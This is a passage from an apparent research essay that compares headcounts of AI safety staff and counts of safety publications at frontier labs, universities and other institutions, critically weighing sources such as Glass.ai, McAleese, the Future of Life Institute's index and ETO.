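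This makes Mentat's breakdown hard to reconcile with the total of 373. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 leaves 254 people at the other three labs. If OpenAI had 200 of them and xAI three, Google DeepMind would have had only 51. That is about the size of its AGI safety team alone in 2024, even though Glass.ai was looking for a much wider range of staff. Either Glass.ai missed a large part of Google DeepMind's safety organisation, or the figure of 200 for OpenAI comes from a different count.

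### Departures and closed teams at OpenAI

Of the frontier labs, OpenAI most clearly lost safety staff in large numbers. In 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power. According to Fortune (2024), the team never received the promised resources. Both leaders resigned in 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after it began.

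The end of Superalignment was a real change in OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show how many researchers the company lost, because a company can close a team and keep its members. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, reports that OpenAI closed another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, and that all seven employees moved to other jobs in the company. Counting that closure as seven losses would be wrong, since OpenAI's total headcount did not change. Whether its safety headcount changed depends on what the seven did next and on whether their earlier work counted as technical safety research. The team's task was to make sure that OpenAI's work benefited humanity, which could include much besides research.

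Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a more useful estimate, because it counts people rather than teams. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his view that nearly half the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left within several months. He was in a better position to know than an outsider collecting data from the web. But he estimated departures without accounting for new hires, and only for a narrow group. OpenAI could have lost half of that group while adding people who worked on jailbreaks or evaluations.

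McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 20 safety staff in 2022 and 15 in 2025. These figures would fit Kokotajlo's account if the company had lost 10 people and then hired 5, but McAleese's range for 2022 was so wide that they would also fit many other histories.

The loss still seemed serious a year later, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (July 2025) recommended that OpenAI "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The main list of recommendations for OpenAI in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concentrates on decision-making and risk thresholds and does not repeat this one. OpenAI may have rebuilt its teams by then, as its statement to Olson would suggest, or the reviewers may have had more pressing concerns.

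Departures have continued. TheZvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson resigned. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches. The three researchers would be 20% of the 15 in McAleese's table but 1.5% of Mentat's 200. Robinson would also be in a count of everyone in safety-related jobs, but might not be in one limited to technical researchers.

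### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the 2026 index asked companies to describe each team focused mainly on technical safety research, which was a chance to get comparable numbers from the labs themselves. Its examples of such research were supervision of highly capable systems, dangerous-capability evaluations, interpretability, alignment evaluations, risk modelling and AI control (methods for limiting the damage a misaligned model could do).

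It also asked them to separate immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention, from more fundamental research. It asked for the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers on each team, with each person assigned to only one team. Full answers would have removed the two largest problems with the outside counts, double counting and unclear definitions.

Five companies returned the questionnaire, and only one gave a number:

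- OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, including interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and work on preventing models from scheming. It gave no staff numbers.
- Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team and safeguards groups, and said it had more. It gave no staff numbers either.
- Meta named a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and an AI security team, again without numbers.
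- Google DeepMind has no answer to this question in the published table, although it answered others.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported "10+" technical FTEs in a safety centre that works on immediate product safety.

Anthropic's answer means nobody outside the company can divide Glass.ai's count of 119 among alignment, interpretability and safeguards. The split matters for counting technical safety staff because most definitions of technical safety research cover interpretability, while a safeguards group may include both researchers who study misuse and engineers who run product filters.

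xAI did not return the questionnaire. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there, which is consistent with Mentat's two or three people but doesn't confirm that number. For the field as a whole, the uncertainty about xAI matters little. A team of three and a team of ten would have almost the same effect on the labs' total.

### The figures side by side

The table gives the available figures for each lab. For 2022 there are only McAleese's estimates, which come to 55 people at three labs.

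| Lab | Date | Figure | Who says so | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Start of 2023 | About 16 to 26 | Calculation from Shah and colleagues | Main team for existential risk |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | Shah and colleagues | The same team, without present-day safety or adversarial robustness |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Nearly half gone in several months | Kokotajlo, in Goldman | Staff focused on long-term risks |
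| OpenAI | February 2026 | 7 | Intelligibberish | Mission Alignment team when it closed |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 200 (unconfirmed) | Mentat | Not stated |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 | Glass.ai, in Mint | Full-time work on safe and trustworthy AI, broadly defined |
| xAI | March 2026 | 2 or 3 (unconfirmed) | Mentat | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | March 2026 | 373 | Glass.ai, in Mint | As for Anthropic |
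| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Mid-2026 | Team names only | The companies, in their answers to Future of Life Institute | Technical safety research |

Google DeepMind is the only lab with figures for the same group at two different dates. Its main safety team almost doubled in less than two years. For Anthropic, the evidence of growth is the gap between McAleese's estimate of 15 researchers in 2022, with an upper bound of 40, and Glass.ai's figure of 119 in 2026. Glass.ai's wider definition must explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because Anthropic was very small in 2022. The number of safety staff at OpenAI fell in 2024, and no reliable figure shows whether it has recovered.

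### Which jobs count as safety

Besides alignment researchers and evaluators, a lab's safety staff can include safeguards staff, who train models to refuse harmful requests and build software to block them; security engineers, who protect the company's systems from intruders; and moderators, who investigate abuse and ban accounts.

Nearly every count would include the alignment researchers and the evaluators. The counts differ on the other groups, which can be large because a product with hundreds of millions of users needs people to run its defences every day. Glass.ai explicitly looked for security work, while Shah and colleagues left out present-day safety. The Future of Life Institute asked for product safety but wanted it kept separate from fundamental research.

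Sorting staff by team name does not reliably separate technical research from other safety work. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists the company's safety teams, which include groups for interpretability, automated alignment research and loss of control. It also lists a mitigations team, whose work ranges from making models resist jailbreaks to banning accounts. A researcher on that team might publish a new defence against jailbreaks while a colleague decides which users to block. Counting the whole team as technical research would include the colleague, and leaving it out would miss the researcher.

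Job titles can mislead in the same way. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes vacancies at OpenAI for people to explain its safety work to the public. One was for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", whose duties included helping to produce retrospectives on the effect of the company's safety efforts. Someone in that job could easily mention AI safety throughout their profile without doing any research.

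The effect of a staffing change on the number of safety staff depends on which work counts as safety. In August 2026, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If all three count as safety work, the move would raise Anthropic's safety staff from Glass.ai's count of 119 to about 269, but a count limited to alignment, interpretability and evaluations would not change.

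A definition that includes only some of the engineers gives an intermediate result. Glass.ai's definition includes security but probably not reliability, meaning keeping a service running. If a third of the engineers went to security and a count added only those engineers, the total would rise to 169, an increase of 42%.

The 150 engineers outnumber all the lab researchers in McAleese's 2025 table. Counting them would make the labs appear to have greatly expanded technical safety research, and the lab share would jump, even though nobody would have left a university or a non-profit and perhaps none of the engineers would be doing research. Security work of this kind may make AI much safer, for example by preventing the theft of a dangerous model, but it differs from the research that people fear the labs have absorbed. A count that includes security engineers at the labs should also include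 those elsewhere.

Comparing the count of 373 inside the labs with McAleese's 514 non-lab researchers would exaggerate the labs' share, because the 373 uses a broader definition. Using his own count of 90 lab researchers would understate that share if he missed many who fit his definition.

### Growing teams and falling shares

Olson mainly argued that safety staff are a tiny part of the labs' workforce. That share can fall even while the safety teams grow, if the rest of the company grows faster. If safety staff grow by a fraction *g* and the whole company by a fraction *h*, the new share is the old share multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*).

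Total headcount at the frontier labs grew very quickly in the early years after ChatGPT. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in one year, apparently 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Google DeepMind's main safety team grew by 39% in 2023. If a safety team at OpenAI had grown at that rate, its share of the staff would have fallen by about a third (1.39/2.05 = 0.68). At Anthropic, the share would have fallen by about 60%. Anthropic would have needed about three and a half times as many safety staff to keep the share constant.

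A rough calculation suggests that the share of Anthropic's staff working on safety did fall over the longer period, by more than half, even as their number grew about eightfold. The 15 researchers in McAleese's figures for 2022 were about 18% of the 85 people who worked there at the start of 2023. Intelligibberish puts the company at about 1,500 employees in early 2026, which would make the 119 safety staff in Glass.ai's figures about 8% of the total.

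All the inputs are weak. McAleese's bounds for Anthropic allow a starting share anywhere from 6% to 47%, and the 1,500 figure comes from an anonymous site. But Glass.ai used a wider definition than McAleese, so if his central estimate is about right, the fall would be even steeper under a consistent definition.

Even at 8%, Anthropic's share would be much larger than its competitors'. The other three labs had 254 safety staff among roughly 9,500 employees, or 2.7%, which brings the average for all four labs down to 3.4%. The 8% figure depends on Anthropic having had about 1,500 employees. With 3,000, its share would have been only 4%.

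Future hiring could lower the shares further. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If Mentat's unconfirmed figure of 200 safety staff were right, OpenAI would have needed to add 156 more to keep their share of employees at 4.4%. Adding 100 would have increased the safety staff by half, but their share would still have fallen to 3.8%.

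Much of the new hiring is for sales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the labs' job advertisements and found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies within a year. At OpenAI they rose from 18% to 28%. These are shares of open jobs, not of existing staff, and they don't directly measure safety hiring. But growth in sales hiring is one way that safety teams can become a smaller share of a company's staff without being cut.

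The share of a company's staff who work on safety is also different from the lab share, which is the share of the field's researchers who work at the labs. Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers among 500 employees, and another 100 safety researchers work elsewhere. If the lab grows to 5,000 employees with 150 safety researchers and the number elsewhere stays the same, safety falls from 10% of the lab's staff to 3%, while the lab's share of the field rises from 33% to 60%. Olson's complaint that the labs devote too little of their workforce to safety and Carlsmith's worry that Anthropic takes too much of the field's talent could therefore both be justified.

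## Safety papers from companies and universities

Papers are easier to count than people because authors sign them and usually name their employers. In the most detailed published comparison, companies account for about a third of the safety papers from eleven leading institutions. It combines 2020 to 2025 into a single period, so it can't show whether the companies' share rose after 2022. Yearly figures exist for AI research as a whole, and they show that companies' share hardly changed.

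### The eleven institutions

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Sruly Rosenblat collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington.

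The team found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, so for those two companies the team used the research pages of their websites, including material that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already collected.

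Strauss and his co-authors then picked out the safety papers in two steps. They first kept every paper that used at least one word from a long list, which included "safety" and "alignment" but also "privacy", "bias", "trust" and "testing". That removed about half of the 9,439. A language model then judged the remaining papers and rejected most of them, leaving 1,178. The researchers don't report how often the model was wrong, and they name three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places.

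The language model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, privacy and security, ethics and bias, the safety of AI agents, risks after deployment, and policy and governance. This is a much broader field than the one McAleese tried to count. It would include papers on racial bias in hiring software and on disclosure rules for AI companies.

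### Full and fractional counting

Suppose two people at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at METR write a paper together. Full counting credits a group with one paper if any author belongs to it, so the companies and the universities each get one. Fractional counting divides the credit among the authors, so the companies get half a paper and the universities get a quarter. The last quarter is left out of the totals because METR isn't one of the eleven institutions.

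Full counting shows how many papers a group had some part in. Fractional counting is closer to a measure of who did the work, although it assumes that every author contributed equally. The two methods give these results:

| | Universities | Companies | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, full counting | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional counting | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, full counting | 6,899 | 2,540 | 27% |
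| All generative AI papers, fractional counting | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |

(The totals for all generative AI papers include the safety papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* prints 6,104 and 2,157 under the label "All Generative AI", but those numbers add up to 9,439 only after including the 1,178 safety papers.)

The companies' share is higher under fractional counting because they write a larger proportion of their papers in-house. They keep 67% of the credit for their safety papers, compared with 55% for universities.

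By either method, the five companies devote a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than the six universities do, at least under this broad definition, although critics complain that companies neglect safety. Safety accounts for about 17% of the companies' output under fractional counting, or 16% according to Strauss and his co-authors, and 12% of the universities' output.

Fractional counting reduces the total from 1,178 safety papers to 693. Most of the missing 485 must represent co-authors at other institutions. The companies' 255 is 22% of all 1,178 papers, which is a better estimate of their share of total authorship, though some of the outside co-authors may work at other companies.

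In the full count, the company and university columns add up to exactly the reported total of 1,178. Their sum should be larger than the number of papers, because a paper written jointly by a Google researcher and a Stanford researcher belongs in both columns. Either the total counts joint papers twice or the team assigned each one to a single column. The effect is probably small, since the team found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups.

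### Citations

The companies lead far more clearly in citations than in papers. The table shows fractional counts for all generative AI research, because the published figures for individual institutions cover the whole sample, not just safety papers.

| | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
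| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| Six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The five companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. Even after Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic, a company paper had roughly a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 1% or 2% for a university paper.

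University researchers write more AI safety papers than companies do, but most of the best-known papers come from companies. This may be one reason people believe the field moved into the labs.

However, citation totals are a poor measure of how much work a group does, because a few papers can dominate them. The sample lacks the roughly 13,000 citations for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

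### Whether the companies' share rose after 2022

The yearly charts in the appendix to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* can't be used to work out the companies' share of safety papers for each year. One shows all generative AI papers by institution from 2020 to 2024, without separating out safety. Another shows safety papers by year and category for the companies but not the universities.

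A single figure for the whole period doesn't show whether the companies' share rose or fell. If half of the safety papers dated from before 2023 and half from after, a combined share of 37% could mean that the companies' share rose from 27% to 47% or fell from 47% to 27%.

The charts give conflicting hints about whether the companies' share of safety papers rose. Their papers on alignment and on testing increased rapidly, which would raise their share unless the universities' safety papers increased just as fast. But the number of generative AI papers of all kinds fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which wrote 63% of the companies' papers in the sample. If its safety papers fell too, the companies' share may have fallen.

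Strauss and his co-authors nevertheless conclude that the field's "center of gravity has migrated from university labs to corporate product groups". Their citation figures show that the companies have great influence, but they don't show a migration, which would require comparing an earlier period with a later one.

### What the sample leaves out

The companies' share depends partly on which eleven institutions the team chose in advance. Adding six more universities would lower it, and adding Amazon and Nvidia would raise it. The list also includes Microsoft, which McAleese and Glass.ai did not count as a frontier lab. Without Microsoft, the companies' share of all generative AI papers falls from 30% to 24%. Their share of safety papers probably falls too, but there are no published totals to check this.

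The paper count excludes non-profits, government institutes and start-ups, and drops their share of the credit when they co-author a paper. In McAleese's headcount for 2025, these three groups had 377 of the 604 technical researchers. Counting only frontier labs and universities would raise the labs' share of his list from 15% to 40%, close to the companies' 37% of fractional safety papers. The similarity is partly luck, because the two counts define safety very differently, but it shows that a paper share of about a third can be consistent with labs employing a much smaller share of the field's researchers.

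The broad definition probably lowers the companies' share. Ethics and bias, one of the eight categories, is far more prominent in the universities' research than in the companies'. The companies' papers are concentrated in alignment and testing. A count limited to technical work on advanced AI would leave out most of the ethics papers, and so would exclude more of the universities' work than the companies'.

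Companies' share of the papers varies widely by topic. In a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, the team found that companies wrote 46% of those that mentioned hallucinations or factual and coding errors, but only 13% of those that mentioned misinformation, phishing or spam. This difference isn't surprising, since companies have a strong commercial reason to work on errors in their products' answers.

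The search terms also exclude some technical safety research. A theoretical paper on how an AI agent should behave under uncertainty might never mention language models or transformers. Most such work would be missing from the universities' totals, but the team counted everything on Anthropic's and OpenAI's research pages as generative AI research.

The team's use of company websites creates errors in both directions. It included research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, though not product promotions or the system cards that describe new models. It would not have included a blog post by a Berkeley research group, and this difference favours the companies. But the team did not collect papers from the websites of Google DeepMind or Meta, so anything those companies published only there is missing. Meta's total of 64 papers in more than five years looks especially low for a company of its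 size. The team thinks that, on balance, it underestimated the companies' impact.

### A baseline from AI research in general

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) gives yearly figures, which the safety count lacks, but for AI research as a whole. It covers papers in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The number of papers tripled from 14,805 in 2022 to 44,832 in 2025.

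A language model (GPT-4o-mini) classified each paper as academic, industry or mixed from the authors' stated affiliations, or from their email addresses if the affiliations were unclear. Its labels matched a human check on 93 of 100 papers. "Industry" here means any company, including banks and carmakers, so these figures don't measure how much of the work came from frontier labs.

Among papers with a known affiliation, the share with at least one industry author fell from 39% in 2022 to 35% in 2025. But the model couldn't classify about 30% of papers in most years, and 37% in 2025. If industry authors were more common among the unclassified papers in 2025 than in earlier years, the apparent fall could be an artefact.

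Maganur and Kejriwal therefore read a random sample of 50 unknown papers from each year and found the affiliations by hand. The share with an industry author was 28% in the 2022 sample and 38% in the 2025 sample. They then divided each year's unknown papers among the three categories in the proportions found in that year's sample.

| Year | Papers | Affiliation unknown | With an industry author, known papers only | With an industry author, after assigning the unknown papers |
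|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 32% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 30% | 38.7% | 35.5% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 28% | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 29% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 37% | 35.4% | 36.3% |

After this correction, industry's share no longer falls and is about one percentage point higher in 2025 than in 2022. Fractional counting would probably give a similar result. If industry authors wrote half of each mixed paper, their share of the credit would be 22% in 2022 and 23% in 2025.

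With a sample of only 50, chance alone could move the corrected share by about four percentage points either way in 2022 and five in 2025, so the change between those years could be anything from a fall of five points to a rise of seven. The dip in 2023 may also be chance. The data for December 2025 are incomplete, with only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000, which is another reason not to rely on the small fall among known papers.

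These figures make the falling paper counts in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* look doubtful. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington all appeared to publish fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, but the number of purely academic AI papers on arXiv grew by 54% in 2024. Gaps in OpenAlex's recent records seem a likelier explanation than a real decline at all three universities. Google DeepMind's steeper fall may be partly real, since the company has reportedly held back some research for competitive reasons.

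### How often companies and universities write together

Joint papers affect how a researcher's move from a university to a company appears in the data. If researchers who moved kept writing with their old colleagues, many of their new papers would count as mixed instead of academic. If they wrote only with their new colleagues, the number of industry-only papers would rise.

Maganur and Kejriwal compared the number of mixed papers with the number they would expect if authors formed teams at random. If a fraction *a* of all authors are academics and the rest, *b*, work in industry, the chance that a random team of *k* people includes both is:

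1 − *a*^*k* − *b*^*k*

Their data imply that about 72% of the authors are academics and 28% work in industry. If teams of five formed at random, 81% would be mixed, with authors from both groups. In most months, 15% to 25% of the papers were mixed. The ratio of actual to expected mixed papers showed no lasting rise and was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, or between about 0.33 and 0.47 after they assigned the unknown papers.

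They interpret the low ratio as a sign of a growing institutional divide, but the level alone is weak evidence for that. People in every field write mainly with colleagues at their own workplace, so a comparison with random teams would probably find a divide between any two groups of employers. And a ratio that stays about the same over five years suggests that the divide is stable rather than growing.

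Most teams stay within one sector, so if many academics had moved to companies, the share of industry-only papers should have risen. After correction for unknown affiliations, that share was 8.6% in 2022 and 8.7% in 2025. AI researchers in general therefore don't seem to have moved into companies in large numbers, relative to the growth of the field, unless many of them stopped publishing when they moved. Safety researchers could be an exception, because they are a small part of the field.

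Older data from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, suggest that the big increase in joint work between companies and universities came before ChatGPT. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) uses affiliations taken directly from 20,549 conference papers, because the usual databases omit many conference papers or record them inaccurately. The proportion of papers with both company and academic authors began to rise around 2018, peaked in 2020 or 2021, and was lower in 2022 and 2023.

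Company involvement varies greatly between collections of papers. Yamauchi and Katsurai classified only 9% of the papers in their collection as joint work, whereas 31% of the arXiv papers with known affiliations in 2022 were mixed. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* reports that only "a small minority" of the AI articles in OpenAlex's full collection have company authors. A trend in company share therefore can't start with a figure from one collection and end with a figure from another.

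### Field-wide totals

The largest counts of safety papers come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312% over that period and rose especially sharply in 2023. By this measure, the field did not shrink in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

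An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The next edition dropped 2017, added 2023 and counted 15,000 more. If ETO did not revise its counts for the other years, at least 15,000 articles, a third of the new total, must date from 2023.

ETO's definition is very broad, and its automated classifier produces some false positives. The 2022 edition includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias, data poisoning and explainable machine learning. McAleese's roughly 300 researchers did not write most of the 30,000 articles, so ETO's growth figure mostly reflects academics who work on fairness, robustness and related problems. It is weak evidence about the much smaller group concerned with advanced AI, which could have shrunk while the total rose.

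The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether. Safety may also have become a slightly larger part of AI research. ETO put its share at about 2% for 2018 to 2023. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly a tenth of all English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, which would make safety's share nearly 3%.

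But the editions aren't fully comparable. In the edition that ends in 2023, 30% of the safety articles had American authors, which would be about 13,500 articles. The newer edition has fewer American articles even though it covers a later period in a growing field. ETO must have revised its data or changed how it calculates the share.

ETO ranks individual companies but doesn't show how safety articles divide between companies and universities each year. The ten most prolific companies have 1,787 safety articles between them, counting joint articles more than once, which is at most about 3% of the total. Several of the ten, including Bosch, IBM and Tencent, are not frontier labs by the definition used in the headcounts, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Papers that those two publish only on their websites are probably missing from ETO's data.

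The companies' share thus ranges from about 3% to 37%, depending mainly on which other institutions are counted. ETO covers universities worldwide, many of them in countries where safety research is growing quickly. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles grew by 365% in China and by 66% in the United States. A sample of six American universities misses most of that growth, which is one reason to doubt that non-lab research as a whole lost ground.

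ETO's citation figures show the same pattern as the eleven-institution sample. Carnegie Mellon, the most prolific organisation in the ranking, has 646 safety articles, averaging 90 citations each. The leading company has 363, averaging 200. A third of that company's articles are among the most-cited 10% for their year, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics. The ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no comparable conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started from an existing set of peer-reviewed papers and added work from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites.

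They classified the papers by the risks they address and the solutions they propose, not by the authors' employers. Even with employers added, the data wouldn't be suitable for measuring the companies' share, because that share would depend largely on the choice of those 35 labs and researchers. The collection is more useful for judging definitions. Three quarters of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, which suggests that a count combining the two fields, like the one in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, includes many researchers who wouldn't say they work on safety.

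Even assigning an employer to each author can be difficult. Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind on the 2026 paper, while Gyevnár lists only Carnegie Mellon. Strauss and his co-authors allowed each author only one institution. Under their rule, assigning Kasirzadeh to Carnegie Mellon would make the paper entirely university work, while assigning her to Google DeepMind would make it half company work.

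## The share of safety in what the labs publish

The frontier labs published more safety research in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, but it is unclear whether safety became a larger share of their published work. Publication counts are a poor guide to how many people do the research. Google DeepMind published slightly less safety research in 2024 than in 2023, even though its main safety team almost doubled in size between the start of 2023 and August 2024.

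### Yearly counts in the Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index has the only count by company and year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Four labs | 22 | 39 | 39 | 23 | 123 |

Alibaba has four publications on the list, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none.

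The count covers research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations. It excludes papers on hallucinations, research on making models more capable, and model cards, the documents companies release with new models. This definition is much closer to McAleese's than to the broad one in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*.

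Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch evaluates the companies' safety practices, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff added the later publications. If they were stricter or more generous than he was, the most recent figures aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones.

The four labs' combined output rose 77% between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI accounted for 10 of the 17 additional publications and Meta for five. In 2025 the total stayed the same, because Anthropic published nine more and the other three labs published nine fewer between them. At the pace of its first five months, 2026 would end with about 55 publications, though five months is a short period to extrapolate from.

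The figures for individual labs are small enough for chance to matter. A lab that averages ten safety papers a year will often publish seven or 13 because of when projects finish. Google DeepMind's fall from 13 to nine is therefore weak evidence of a decline, but Anthropic's rise from seven to 20 is too large to dismiss as chance.

OpenAI's figures also fit poorly with what happened to its staff. It published 12 pieces of safety research in 2024, its highest yearly figure, despite the departures that Kokotajlo described. Papers often appear long after the work on them begins, so the departures might not have reduced output until 2025, when the count fell, but only to nine.

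### Papers by topic

The institute's count begins in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It groups those 31 months into a single period, so its results show which problems the labs worked on but not whether output grew.

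A paper qualified if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. It also had to be about developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accidents. That excluded research on protecting models from theft and on fixing problems after release. The team checked the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv for papers with safety-related terms in their titles. They assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best.

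| Approach | Aim | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of people's judgements in training | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a model's internal activity represents | 17 | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 |
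| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs accurately | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe in principle, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 0 | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build deliberately flawed models in order to study them | 1 | 1 |
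| **Total** | | **61** | **80** |

(The figure of 31 is the 80 minus the other categories.) The team also looked for papers on AI control and on multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from interactions between AI systems, but found none.

The first version of the study, from September 2024, had 61 papers in eight categories. When Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared it on LessWrong a month later, it had 80 papers in nine. Both versions cover the same companies and months, so the increase reflects a correction to the collection, not a rise in the labs' output. More than half of the 19 extra papers are about human feedback, and two are about unlearning, the new category. A 31% correction could easily hide a year's real growth or be mistaken for it.

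Even the longer list is incomplete. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that the data left out about half of his company's interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts he considered comparable to some the team had counted for Anthropic, and two more papers that would qualify under a broad definition.

Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and that DeepMind's website did not link to them. Adding them only because a reader had noticed them would have treated the companies inconsistently. The team had accepted each company's own labels for the blog posts, and Anthropic labeled its posts as papers on its website.

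His reply is fair, but the rules still favour Anthropic, which wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers (71%) in the first version. Adding all seven of Conmy's items would reduce that share to 50%. The omissions may also affect *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which reuses part of this collection.

A company may have worked on a subject even if its category is empty. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research and developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. Papers from this work are missing because, for example, the first author was from outside the company or the title, like "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms.

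Google's April 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, would also have distorted a breakdown by year. The study counts DeepMind alone before the merger and the combined company afterwards, so papers from former Brain researchers would show up as growth even if nobody had started new safety work.

The companies might have done much of the work in the largest category anyway, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, also makes chatbots more useful. Conmy thought the team had defined this category very broadly. Excluding it leaves 49 of the 80 papers.

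Readers also disagreed about what the total implied for the field. One took it as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the labs, and said he wouldn't be surprised if outsiders had published more papers than that on unlearning alone. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, rejected paper counts as a way to settle the matter, but thought outside research was competitive with the labs' and had probably contributed more to safety overall. Stein-Perlman himself calls counting papers crude because it doesn't measure their quality.

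### Safety as a share of each lab's output

Safety's share of a lab's publications can fall even as the number of safety publications grows, and the same is true of staff. Lennart Finke tried to measure this share in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

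A Gemini language model estimated from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no. For each company, he then fitted a trend line of connected straight segments showing how likely a publication was to be about safety over time.

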